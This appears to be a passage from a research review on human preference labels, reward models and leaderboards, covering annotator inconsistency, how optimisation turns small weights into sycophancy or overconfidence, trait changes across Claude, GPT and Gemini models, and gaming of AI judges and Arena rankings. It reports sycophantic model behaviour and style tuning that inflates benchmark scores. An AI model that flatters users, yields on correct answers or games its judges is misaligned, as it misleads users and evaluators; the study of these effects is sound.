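Chen and colleagues found strong evidence that people differ in the weight they give to response length. The average weight is 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants prefer shorter responses when the other features are equal.

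These people are hard to identify. The median participant had only six conversations, and for most features, a person's preferences varied between conversations at least as much as they differed from other people's. When the researchers split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights separately for each half, the two sets of weights had an average correlation of 0.021. A simulation in which people differed by the estimated amount produced similarly low correlations, so the low figure doesn't rule out real differences between people.

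Information about the person therefore barely improved predictions. A model that treated everyone alike put 65.8% of response pairs in the right order. The table shows the effect of adding information and, in the last row, of replacing the method.

| Change to the prediction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Comments about length and format from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's past ratings of each model | +0.13 |
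| Feature weights from the person's other conversations | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| A better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 points is about one extra correct pair in 770, while 1.11 points is one in 90. The better pooled model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, so the effect of one feature can depend on another. Demographic data made predictions worse, presumably because the model learned patterns that didn't hold for new people.

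Movva and colleagues had more success because they had more labels per person and corrected only the weight on which people differed most. They measured AUC instead of accuracy, so the two gains are not directly comparable.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran a more demanding test by asking people to use the personalised models. They invited PRISM's participants back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which:

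- **Generic:** Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta.
- **Pooled:** the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings.
- **Personalised:** the same model after a version of DPO that also learns ten "soft tokens" for each user. These are strings of numbers that the system places before the user's prompt. Each user's tokens are a weighted mix of components shared by all users, so the system can learn something about a person from a few ratings.
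- **Prompted:** a Llama model whose instructions included the user's demographics, in some cases with a written summary of their preferences.

Shown one answer from each model, participants preferred the personalised model's 31.8% of the time, the pooled one's 28.5%, the generic one's 22.0% and the prompted one's 17.7%. After longer conversations, they rated the personalised model 5.8 points above the generic one on a 100-point scale, and the pooled one 4.3 points above it. Training on other people's preferences therefore provided about three-quarters of the improvement.

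Length explains some of these results. The prompted models wrote the shortest first answers, averaging 262 characters, against 306 for the generic model and about 355 for the two fine-tuned ones. The odds of a response being picked rose 57% with each extra 100 characters. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the penalty for prompting mostly disappeared, and the personalised model's advantage over the generic one shrank but remained.

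They also had GPT-5.4 score the conversations for four traits. Fine-tuning made the models more specific, but also more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait, even at the same length. Ratings given minutes after a conversation can't show whether people would still want sycophancy after a year of it.

Simulated users can't easily replace these participants, because an AI judge can match pooled preferences closely and still predict an individual's preferences poorly. GPT-4o was given each person's profile and four conversations, then asked to rank the models as that person would. Across all participants, its rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with how strongly people favoured each model. But it identified an individual's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

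### When the same person answers differently

A personal weight is only useful if the person's preferences last. Stated preferences seem to last. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of an ideal AI they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. But it is easy to agree with your own old statement, and nearly half of them edited theirs when given the chance.

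Their judgements of particular conversations were less stable. At the end of each session, participants rated the four models and then ranked them. They ranked their highest-rated model first only 68.8% of the time, although they gave both answers within minutes of each other and about the same conversations.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, take this problem further and argue that many labels do not record a preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political question months apart, many gave answers that were barely related. They had no opinion and answered because someone had asked. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response:

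- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no preference.
- A **constructed preference** is one that the person forms on the spot, from whatever the wording or situation brings to mind.
- A **measurement artefact** comes from the task, for example when someone misreads a response.
- A **genuine preference** stays much the same over time and across different wordings.

They found 44 cases in PRISM where one person had rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

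These proportions are weak evidence about preference data in general. The researchers selected only inconsistent cases and assigned the categories themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They decided that nobody could have one about greetings, so they classified every inconsistent greeting as a non-attitude.

PRISM participants also rated several responses side by side. The same greeting might score 100 next to three worse responses and 50 next to three better ones. If someone used the scale more generously on one day than on another, their preference labels would not change.

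The estimate of how often annotators are inconsistent also needs caution. The paper reports that 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM, or 19.9%, had scores at least 15 points apart, but it also reports that the typical annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs. An appendix counts 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. The larger count may include pairs of different responses to one prompt, since four responses produce six such pairs. Annotators were asked to score those responses differently, so different scores within these pairs would not show inconsistency.

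A second test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power while "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

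The annotators as a group also rated the first reactor prompt about 15 points higher. Perhaps the wording influenced them, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, or "maximise power output" sounded more like a legitimate engineering problem. For two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of the pairs of ratings were that far apart.

The paper's most practical claim is that inconsistency lowers harm ratings. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on some prompts. But the paper counts annotators as inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot between different prompts on the same theme, relative to how much their ratings varied overall. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones would also give varied ratings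 within a theme, so removing such people could raise the average harm rating without making the data more valid.

### What unstable answers do to an attribute weight

Suppose annotators choose the longer response 70% of the time when they have a preference, but answer at random on 30% of pairs. The longer response then wins

$$0.7 \times 0.70 + 0.3 \times 0.50 = 64\%$$

of the pairs, and its weight falls from 0.85 to 0.58. Random answers shrink a weight towards zero but don't reverse it. They can, however, make two datasets look different when only the annotators' attention differs.

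Constructed preferences are harder to deal with because they are not random. For example, a tendency to overlook errors in confident answers would raise the weight for confidence in every sample collected the same way. More data would make the estimate of that weight more precise, but it wouldn't bring it closer to what people would want on reflection.

Ghafouri and colleagues anticipate the objection that statistical models already allow for noise. On this view, someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and the researchers accept that training on it can be reasonable. They reply that the same 75% could come from the order of the responses or the wording of the question, and that identifying the cause would take repeated measurements, even with a better noise model. They also leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce better reward models.

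Repeated measurements can be inexpensive. One proposal is to show annotators 5–8% of their items a second time, at least 20 items later. For a job with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. In the example above, repeated pairs would reveal that some choices were random, so the researcher could correct the weight, but they would not reveal a bias that affects a person the same way each time.

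### What a weight means depends on the annotator's role

How much this matters depends on why the developer consulted annotators. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for them: extension, evidence and authority. In the extension role, annotators apply the developer's standards on its behalf. In the evidence role, their choices are evidence about something else, such as which answer is more accurate. In the authority role, their choices count because they are entitled to a say in how the model behaves.

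One example is a positive weight for length, estimated from choices like the one between the long, wrong answer about the Hundred Years' War and the short, correct one.

If annotators are an extension of the developer, an attribute's weight shows how they applied the developer's instructions. A developer that asked for accuracy above all should treat a large weight for length as a labelling error and fix the guidelines. Whether the 18% who prefer prose are following the guidelines better or worse than the others depends on what the guidelines say about lists.

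If annotators' choices are treated as evidence of which answer is better, the weight they give to length is useful only as far as length helps identify that answer. Developers should then trust annotators who know the subject more than those who don't. A historian's choice of the short answer is better evidence about the dates than ten votes from people who never checked them. Disagreement is a reason to check which answer is correct, and a preference for confident errors is a bias even if it is stable.

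If annotators have **authority**, the developer has some duty to respect the weight they give to length, even if it would have chosen differently. It then matters a great deal who took part and whether they had a real preference, because a random click doesn't reflect what anyone wants. Averaging also needs a justification, since a majority that likes lists has no obvious right to impose them on the 18% when the model could give each person the format they want.

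An annotator can have different roles for different attributes of the same response. A user's choice can determine how long an answer about a war should be, but not the year the war ended.

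## What reward models and trained assistants take from the labels

A developer can train an assistant on preference labels without working out any attribute weights. An attribute that helped responses win can gain or lose influence when the reward model learns from the labels, and again when the assistant trains against the reward model. It can also get mixed up with something else. Researchers have traced agreement with the user furthest through these two steps, because of its link to sycophancy.

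### Agreement in the HH-RLHF labels

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first examined the preference labels. They took 15,000 random pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, authoritative or funny. They then fitted the kind of Bayesian regression that Li and colleagues later used.

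The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices on held-out pairs, while a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. The regression's features came much closer to a reward model's accuracy than the autoencoder's did on this dataset, perhaps because GPT-4 read the whole conversation.

Two of the features recorded which response agreed better with the views the user had stated or implied. The regression could not reliably separate their effects, so Sharma and colleagues report one combined effect. Matching the user's views remained among the best predictors of which response was chosen when they left out parts of the data or dropped other features, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted choices better. Truthful responses also had an advantage. No feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points (a regression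 weight of about 0.24).

The true effect of agreement may be larger than this estimate, because the regression used a prior ten times narrower than Li and colleagues' and so pulled weights more strongly toward zero. This hardly matters for a feature that differs between the two responses in most of the 15,000 pairs. But if a feature differed in only 1,000 pairs and was unrelated to the other features, and responses with it won 60% of those pairs, we calculate that the regression would put their chance of winning at about 51%. Users express a view in only some conversations, so the prior may have shrunk the weight on agreement considerably.

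However, the feature covers more than sycophancy. GPT-4 had to identify which response agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". Someone who says they prefer vegetarian food should get vegetarian recipes, and a response that provides them would score well on this feature without being flattering.

### What reaches the reward model

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small OpenAssistant model to find out what a reward model learns from these labels. The earlier version had trained on three datasets for tasks such as summarising and answering questions, and the later version had also trained on HH-RLHF.

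GPT-4-Turbo marked the responses in all 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Two were target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which developers want the reward model to learn. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which it may learn by accident. The researchers then regressed the reward on the features:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

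Here $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ shows feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha_i$ accounts for the prompt that both texts in pair $i$ share. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, which Revel and colleagues call the feature imprint, is the number of reward points associated with the feature when the other features are equal.

Training on HH-RLHF raised the reward model's imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09. If the model's scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.09 gives a harmless response an 89% chance of beating an otherwise similar harmful one. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward model therefore learned to favour harmlessness, as intended, but kept some of its earlier preference for eloquent responses.

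The later version still scored the rejected response above the chosen one in 26% of the pairs it had trained on, compared with 43% for the earlier version. Revel and colleagues call this share alignment resistance. Their definition covers the whole dataset, although the paper's abstract could be read as limiting the 26% to pairs where GPT-4-Turbo disagreed with the human label.

| Earlier version matches the label | Later version matches the label | Share of pairs | GPT-4-Turbo agrees with the label |
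|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 48% | 86% |
| no | yes | 26% | 74% |
| no | no | 18% | 34% |
| yes | no | 8% | 47% |

The 8% in the last row amounts to about one in seven of the pairs that the earlier version had ranked correctly.

The reward model's 26% resistance is close to the error rate of the much larger reward model that Sharma and colleagues cite. HH-RLHF's labels are also noisy. When the smaller model kept disagreeing with a label, GPT-4-Turbo usually disagreed with it too, which suggests that many of those labels were odd choices. This evidence covers only a minority of the pairs, because GPT-4-Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of them. The two models may also share a bias from similar pretraining data, which Revel and colleagues could not test.

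Resistance, where the reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one, was more likely when the chosen response was sexually explicit or manipulative, or when the rejected one was eloquent or harmless. The model had learned the general pattern in the labels and scored against the exceptions. Scoring against exceptions is useful when they are mistakes, but not when they reflect a minority taste.

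Revel and colleagues also had a small language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. Among the features they tested, only sentiment had a significant effect. The odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong response rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. This is modest evidence that a more positive tone raises reward, because a single rewrite can change other things too, as Reber and colleagues showed.

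### What the reward model brings with it

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) investigates how much of that earlier learning remains. The researchers had each reward model score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as a response to a prompt, then used tools from psycholinguistics to compare the values that the highest- and lowest-scoring words express.

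Reward models built on Meta's Llama differed systematically from those built on Google's Gemma. The researchers traced the difference to the base models, which assign different probabilities to the same words. They turned the differences in log-probability into an implicit reward, similar to the one in DPO, and found the same biases.

Public reward models differ in both training data and base model, so the researchers also trained their own reward models on different base models, controlling the source and amount of preference data. The differences remained, so two developers could train on the same labels and get reward models with different values. Scores for single words may not predict scores for whole answers well, but the controlled comparison is strong evidence that a reward model's preferences don't come only from the labels.

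### How optimisation enlarges a small weight

The next step can turn a slight preference into a habit. Rafailov and colleagues show that, with an RLHF drift penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible assistant is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reward adds $w$ points for an attribute that is unrelated to everything else affecting the reward. Training then multiplies the odds that the assistant shows the attribute by $e^{w/\beta}$, so even a small weight can have a large effect when $\beta$ is small.

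In the HH-RLHF regression, agreement with the user has a weight of 0.24, which means the labels favoured it in only 56 of every 100 otherwise equal pairs. If an assistant agrees with a user's mistaken view 10% of the time before this training, that weight raises the figure to about 12% with $\beta = 1$ and about 55% with $\beta = 0.1$.

The same calculation shows how a mild dislike of uncertainty could produce an overconfident assistant. Our invented human weight for admitting limits was −0.20. If the starting model says "I don't know" in 30% of its answers to hard questions, it would do so in about 5% after optimisation with $\beta = 0.1$. When asked how many people died in the Hundred Years' War, the assistant would then usually give a confident figure, whether or not it had a good source.

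Training rarely reaches this optimum, and attributes are usually related. If the reward model also scores accuracy well, it will penalise some of the false agreement and false confidence. We therefore need experiments to learn what optimisation does in practice.

### Sycophancy under optimisation

Sharma and colleagues tracked three forms of sycophancy while optimising responses against the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Anthropic had trained that reward model on AI judgements of harmlessness and human judgements of helpfulness, including some of the HH-RLHF data.

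- **Feedback sycophancy** means judging an argument more favourably when the user says they like it than when they say they dislike it.
- **Answer sycophancy** means changing the answer to a factual question to fit the user's suggestion.
- **Mimicry sycophancy** means repeating a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong poet, without correcting it.

Their first method was best-of-N sampling. They drew 32 responses to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, then used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring response from groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. Larger groups mean stronger optimisation. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as the groups grew.

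The reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 used the same reward model, and this time mimicry sycophancy rose during training, as did feedback sycophancy. In a separate training run with an older reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry sycophancy showed no clear trend.

The reward model alone therefore doesn't determine the result. Best-of-N sampling only selects from responses the model already produces, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model. The two experiments also started from different models and used different prompts. Truthful responses earn reward too, so optimisation could reduce sycophancy on prompts where the reward model identifies the correct answer and increase it elsewhere.

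To test whether the reward model could do better, Sharma and colleagues added an exchange before each response it scored, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. Best-of-N sampling then consistently selected less sycophantic responses. The reward model evidently had some of the information needed to identify sycophancy, but its ordinary scores did not fully reflect it.

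### When the false answer is more convincing

The worst case is a false answer that is also well written. To study it, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that organic farming uses no pesticides. For each one, they compared a response that endorsed the user's mistake to two truthful responses, one that only corrected the user and one that also explained why the user was wrong.

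The Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic response above the bare correction 95% of the time. Length and detail could explain much of this, because the bare correction gave no further information. The fuller correction usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions it lost 45% of the time. (Sharma and colleagues graded the difficulty of a misconception by how likely Claude 2 said it was to be true.)

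Crowdworkers showed a similar pattern. They usually chose the fuller correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs, so they weren't rewarding agreement with their own opinions. They had no internet access, and the more persuasive response may have convinced them. So preference labels can give weight to agreeing with the user even if annotators want the truth.

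The comparison deliberately favored the sycophantic responses. To make them persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that an earlier reward model scored highest. They did not select the truthful responses this way. The results show what could happen with a capable and persuasive assistant, but they don't estimate how often annotators choose falsehoods in ordinary data.

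In a final test, Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 responses for each misconception, and had the Claude 2 reward model choose the best one. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen responses were sycophantic. A selector that picked a truthful response whenever one was available still chose sycophantic responses about 25% of the time, because sometimes none of the samples was truthful. The reward model's choices therefore accounted for most of the sycophancy that remained after selection.

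### Traits in Claude, GPT and Gemini models

Outsiders usually can't see the preference data or reward models behind commercial assistants, but they can compare the finished models. Findeis and colleagues compared ten models with GPT-4o using 500 English prompts from Chatbot Arena.

The table shows how each trait's strength, as scored by Gemini-2.5-Flash, changed from the earliest to the latest model tested in each family: Claude-3.7-Sonnet to Claude-Opus-4.7, GPT-5-Chat to GPT-5.3-Chat, and Gemini-2.5-Pro to Gemini-3.1-Pro. Positive values again mean more of the trait than GPT-4o. The second column gives each trait's strength in Arena users' labels from 2024.

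| Trait | Arena labels | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | −0.26 → 0.09 | 0.23 → −0.58 | 0.74 → 0.59 |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | −0.21 → 0.30 | 0.42 → −0.47 | 0.70 → 0.50 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 | 0.00 → 0.20 | 0.13 → 0.01 | 0.57 → 0.48 |
| Compliments the user's question | 0.02 | −0.07 → −0.01 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.55 → 0.03 |
| Agrees more with the user | 0.04 | 0.00 → −0.01 | 0.00 → −0.01 | 0.08 → 0.03 |
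| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 | −0.02 → 0.02 | −0.01 → 0.02 | −0.06 → −0.04 |
| Uses more humour | 0.02 | 0.01 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.06 → 0.06 |
| Contains less harmful information | −0.02 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.01 → 0.00 |

The Claude models moved in the direction that Arena voters favoured on length, formatting and confidence. The GPT models moved the other way on length and formatting. GPT-5.1-Chat, which came between the two in the table, was even less verbose than GPT-5.3-Chat, at −0.85. If Arena-style labels had been the main influence on the GPT models, we would expect their responses to have become longer and more heavily formatted.

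The GPT family was also the least stable. For each trait, Findeis and colleagues took the largest difference between any two models in a family. Across all 40 traits, that difference averaged 0.26 for GPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini, even though the GPT models were released closer together.

A trait can disappear from one model to the next. Gemini-2.5-Pro complimented users' questions far more than GPT-4o did, but in Gemini-3-Pro, the next model tested, the trait had a strength of −0.03. Arena voters only slightly favoured compliments, so their labels give little reason to expect either the high level or the drop.

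The figures for rare traits are less informative. Findeis and colleagues had removed offensive prompts, which left the models few opportunities to produce harmful information, so the near-zero values in the last row are weak evidence about safety. The humour results depend on the scorer. When Claude-Haiku-4.5 scored the responses, the Claude family's humour rose from 0.00 to 0.32, a much larger change than in the table.

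The scorers also differed on GPT-5.1-Chat's confidence, which Gemini-2.5-Flash scored at −0.12 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 at 0.44. Their scores agreed more for the Gemini models. Both scored these models as more confident than GPT-4o and less likely to acknowledge limitations, although the second difference was close to zero in Gemini-2.5-Flash's scores.

Findeis and colleagues checked whether the scorers favoured models from their own families, using the GPT models as a baseline. The average effect was small, at about 0.02 in each case, but it reached 0.54 on individual traits. This could be favouritism, or the scorers may interpret some traits differently. Either way, a difference between two families on one trait needs confirmation from a second scorer.

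### Finding the cause of a trait

Even a trait that every scorer detects may not come from preference labels, because a company may also change a model's style on purpose through fine-tuning examples or instructions. The comparisons above also all use GPT-4o as the reference, and OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o with human feedback. If such training made every assistant more confident, including GPT-4o, these comparisons could miss the effect.

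Comparing the same model at different stages of training is more informative. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or fine-tuning on examples had probably contributed. They also point out that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, but the one used in training did not.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five open model lineages and found that sycophancy comprises several behaviours with different origins. One of these, abandoning a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every checkpoint that had further training. When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of these further-trained models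 gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

This indicates that the behaviour arises after pretraining, but does not show that preference labels caused it. Later training also includes fine-tuning on example responses. Yao and colleagues' result implies that the behaviour is already present after that stage, so the model may have learned it from those examples before any preference labels were used.

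This behaviour also shows why we can't predict what an assistant will do from one weight. When Sharma and colleagues replied to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Such an apology combines admitting limits, as Li and colleagues define it, which Arena voters disliked, with agreeing with the user, which they liked. Weights estimated mainly from ordinary answers don't show which attribute will matter more when a user objects.

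Developers sometimes announce that a model's trait was a mistake. Findeis and colleagues cite two cases at OpenAI. In 2025, the company withdrew a ChatGPT model that flattered users and agreed with them too much. In 2026, it published an explanation of why its models kept mentioning goblins. Findeis and colleagues summarise the cause as flawed personality training, meaning training intended to give a model a particular character. A researcher who saw only the finished models might have mistakenly looked in the preference data for evidence that people like goblins.

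To show that labels caused a trait, researchers need to train the same starting model on different labels and change nothing else, as some relabelling experiments do. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* instead keeps the preference data the same and changes the base model. Changing the base model also changes the values a reward model learns, so attribute weights estimated from labels aren't enough to predict what a model trained on those labels will reward.

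## What attribute weights do to judge scores and leaderboards

A judge's preferences affect a model's published scores as well as its training. Suppose a model's answers on AlpacaEval always show more of an attribute with weight $w$ than the reference answers do, but are otherwise equally good. The model then wins a share $\sigma(w)$ of the comparisons, so a weight of 0.41 raises its score from 50% to 60%.

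Leaderboards based on human votes usually convert Bradley-Terry scores to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On that scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so one unit of log-odds is worth $400/\ln 10$, or about 174 points. An attribute therefore adds about

$$174 \times w \times \bar d$$

points to a model's score, where $\bar d$ is the average amount by which its responses exceed its opponents' on that attribute. With $w = 0.41$ and $\bar d = 1$, the gain is 71 points. For comparison, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard of human votes, on which only 53 points separated the first model from the seventh.

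### Writing for the judge

Li and colleagues tested whether they could use their estimated weights to change a model's benchmark scores. They gave four models a system message, an instruction that comes before the user's query. It told the model to show either the three attributes the judge favoured most for that kind of request or the three it favoured least. The table shows how many percentage points each model's AlpacaEval 2.0 score changed compared with no system message. For the human judges, the attributes came from the weights of Arena voters.

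| Model | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging: most / least favoured | GPT-4-Turbo judging: most / least favoured | Humans judging: most / least favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | +12.88 / −3.20 | −0.57 / −5.10 | +3.75 / −2.50 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | +14.47 / −2.02 | +0.71 / −0.42 | 0.00 / −5.00 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +28.83 / −0.69 | +2.76 / −3.12 | +1.25 / −20.00 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | +31.94 / +2.04 | +0.76 / −27.92 | 0.00 / −15.00 |

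GPT-4-Turbo also wrote AlpacaEval's reference answers, so its score without a system message is 50.00%. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, a system message asking for the favoured attributes raised the score to 81.94%. The same model wrote both sets of answers, so the gain can't come from greater knowledge.

The pattern reversed when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. The favoured attributes raised its own score by only 0.76 points, while the least favoured ones cut it to 22.08%. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo may be easier to influence because its reasoning is weaker. Another likely reason is that prompting can't produce every attribute a judge favours. Avoiding severe errors was among GPT-4-Turbo's three most favoured attributes for all eleven kinds of request, but an instruction to be accurate can't supply a date the model lacks. GPT-4-Turbo's least favoured attributes included informal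 expressions and, for some requests, admitting limits, which any model can add when prompted.

The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4-Turbo is hard to influence in general, because each judge had its own list of attributes and so scored different answers. A list with more style attributes might have worked better on GPT-4-Turbo. The comparison also lacks a neutral system message. Even the least favoured attributes raised GPT-4-Turbo's score by 2.04 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo judging, so simply having an instruction may have changed the answers.

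In the small human check, two of the researchers judged answers to 80 queries, so each query counts for 1.25 percentage points. The largest gain was three queries, which could easily be due to chance. The largest loss is more convincing, because GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 23.75% to 3.75%, or from 19 wins to 3. But the judges knew what the experiment was meant to show, and they may have recognised answers written to be unappealing.

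Li and colleagues also trained two small models, Alpaca-7B and Alpaca-13B, with DPO. They took the preference labels from the fitted regression instead of the judge, and kept only pairs in which the regression predicted at least a 65% chance of one response winning. This left about 4,000 pairs for each judge. To train against a judge's preferences, they reversed the labels.

Training Alpaca-7B towards the preferences of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the judge, raised its AlpacaEval score from 6.52% to 17.34%, and training against them lowered it to 4.08%. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the model's MT-Bench score rose from 3.90 out of 10 to 4.61 when it was trained towards the judge's preferences and fell to 2.88 when it was trained against them. With the same judge, Alpaca-13B's MT-Bench score barely rose (3.95 to 3.98) after training towards the preferences, but dropped by 0.90 points after training against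 them.

These results show that the attribute weights capture enough of a judge's preferences to influence its scores, even under the benchmarks' different judging instructions. They are weaker evidence of manipulation, because a model that learns to avoid severe errors has improved, and training on reversed labels may have taught a model to make those errors.

Both judges date from November 2023, so the effects may differ in size for current judges. The newer judges that Cao and colleagues tested also had stable weights, which a developer could estimate and target. But the weights varied between judges, so an answer tailored to one judge would suit another less well. Tailoring style should therefore be less effective with a panel of different judges, except where they share a preference. They may share one for length, since several recent judges favour longer answers.

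### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

A similar problem affected Arena's rankings in April 2025. Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 Maverick model, but the version on Chatbot Arena was a different, "experimental" one. Some users noticed that the two behaved differently. Arena responded that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles.

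Findeis and colleagues gave the prompts from these battles to the public version and had a model compare each pair of responses. The Arena version was more verbose, with a strength of 0.97, which means that its response was more verbose in at least 97% of pairs. It also used more bold and italics (0.96), was more enthusiastic (0.95) and engaged more actively with the user (0.95). It was less formal (−0.37) and followed the requested output format less strictly (−0.14), so some users may have received a livelier answer that fitted their instructions less well.

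In the 2024 Arena data, the more verbose response won about 58% of the time. If that held for these two versions, and nothing else about them affected the votes, the extra length would have put the Arena version about 56 Elo points ahead of the public one. This rough estimate includes the effect of any extra information that came with the length, but not the effects of enthusiasm and formatting.

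A developer can also benefit from style without planning to. Arena's *FAQ* explains that companies test unreleased models on the site under codenames, often submitting several variants to find the best one. If a company releases the variant that wins the most votes, it will tend to select whichever style voters like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticises undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores on Arena. Reporting only the best of several noisy scores also usually gives a score that is too high.

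### Controlling for length and formatting

Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to remove the effect of length from an AI judge's scores. It fits a regression to the judge's choices, with the difference in length between the two responses as one of the inputs. It then sets that difference to zero and reports the win rate that the regression predicts. The length term is

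$$\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\text{standard deviation of } (\ell_A-\ell_B)}\right)$$

where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the two lengths. The tanh function levels off, so a gap of four standard deviations counts hardly more than a gap of two (1.00 against 0.96). This correction would not remove gains from other attributes, such as confidence or formatting.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applies a similar idea to human votes. LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, added style differences to the formula behind its rankings:

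$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z\big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the scores of the two models, $z$ lists the style differences between their responses, and $\gamma$ contains a weight for each difference. The four style features are length and the numbers of Markdown headers, lists and bold elements. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two responses by their combined total, then normalises the result. A 20-token gap therefore matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

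In the Hundred Years' War pair, response A is far longer than response B. If the weight for length is positive, the regression gives A a predicted advantage whichever model wrote it. A vote for A therefore raises its model's score less than it would in the ordinary ranking, while a vote for B raises its model's score more.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the weights are per standard deviation, as is usual, a response that is longer by one standard deviation of relative length would win about 56% of votes against an otherwise equal one. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer responses tend to contain more lists.

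The corrections moved some models a long way. The table shows ranks among all models in August 2024.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

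Plain formatting seems to have hurt Claude 3 Opus's standing more than short answers did. LMSYS says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with controls for both length and formatting, its overall rank didn't change and its rank on hard prompts rose only from fourth to third. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first in every version of the ranking.

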